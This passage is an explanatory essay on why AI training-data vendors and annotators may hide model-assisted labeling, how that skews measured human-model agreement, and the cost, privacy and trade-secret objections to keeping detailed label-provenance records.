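Vendors have a commercial reason not to disclose their use of models. They sell "human data" at prices that reflect hours of human work, and a customer who learned that annotators had accepted most of the labels from a model could ask for a discount. A record that names the model might also be evidence of a breach of contract, because leading AI companies generally forbid customers to use their models' output to develop competing models.

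When annotators secretly use chatbots, vendors unknowingly record model-assisted labels as unassisted. Such false entries can do more harm than missing ones. Suppose people working without assistance agree with a model on 70% of items. If a tenth of the labels recorded as unassisted are copied from the model, measured agreement rises to 73%, and the model appears closer to human opinion than it is.

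If a label's origin wasn't recorded, a text detector can't recover it from a single letter. A "B" that an annotator chose after ten minutes' thought is identical to a "B" copied from a chatbot. Detectors can't determine the origin of a bounding box either, because it is just four numbers.

Customers may suspect that labels are model-generated without being able to prove it. The Information's *The Startups Taking on Scale AI—In Robotics*, an undated article from when Scale AI was worth $14 billion, reports that the warehouse robotics company Dexterity had bought labels from Scale to identify items in images. Robert Sun, a founding engineer, said that the company was unimpressed by their quality and that they seemed almost AI-generated. His impression is not evidence of how Scale made the labels, and careless people can produce similar work.

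A couple of years later, Dexterity switched to Segments.ai, whose software also let Dexterity's own employees label images. Labeling in-house is one way for a buyer to know how the work was done. But Segments passed much of its labeling to smaller companies, and records can go missing at each additional company.

Records also disappear when developers combine datasets. Skywork's developers put all the pairs that their public sources described as human-labeled into the part of the project that people helped check. They largely had to trust those descriptions. If a source had called model-assisted labels "human", this would have affected which pairs people helped check.

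### Objections to detailed records

At one kilobyte per record, records for all 26 million of Skywork's pairs would fit in 26 gigabytes, so storage is not a serious obstacle. Collecting the first answer costs far more. If an annotator earns $30 an hour and needs a minute to answer before seeing the suggestion, each first answer costs 50 cents, or $50,000 for 100,000 items. Collecting it for a random 5% of those items would cost $2,500. Most of the other fields describe what the vendor's software did, so the software can fill them in automatically.

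The stronger objection is that recording how a label was made also tracks the worker who made it. A vendor can use the recorded times and changed answers to rank annotators, cut their pay or dismiss them, and some vendors already monitor workers' whole computers. The minimal record needs no screenshots or keystrokes. The vendor can also replace names with codes that customers can't trace to a person, and round the times. But even rounded times would pressure slow, careful workers if managers used them to set targets.

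Punishing annotators for using outside tools would also make the field that records those tools unreliable. If annotators lose their jobs for admitting that they asked a chatbot, nearly every record will contain "none". Vendors could accept an honest report without penalty and exclude the label where the project requires unassisted work, though they would then need other ways to discourage constant chatbot use.

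Companies also have some reason to worry about trade secrets. Complete records would reveal which models a developer uses for drafts, which items it considers difficult and how it checks quality. In the California case, xAI argues that even a partial account of its data sources could tip off rivals. California replies that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state, arguing that the public needs more information about these systems and that the law doesn't appear to place an undue burden on xAI.

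However, full records do not have to be public. A vendor can give them to the customer under a confidentiality agreement, and the developer can publish only totals, such as the percentage of preference labels that annotators gave after seeing a suggestion. That percentage would reveal very little about how to build a competing model. The European form already has space for it in the optional comments under section 2.6.
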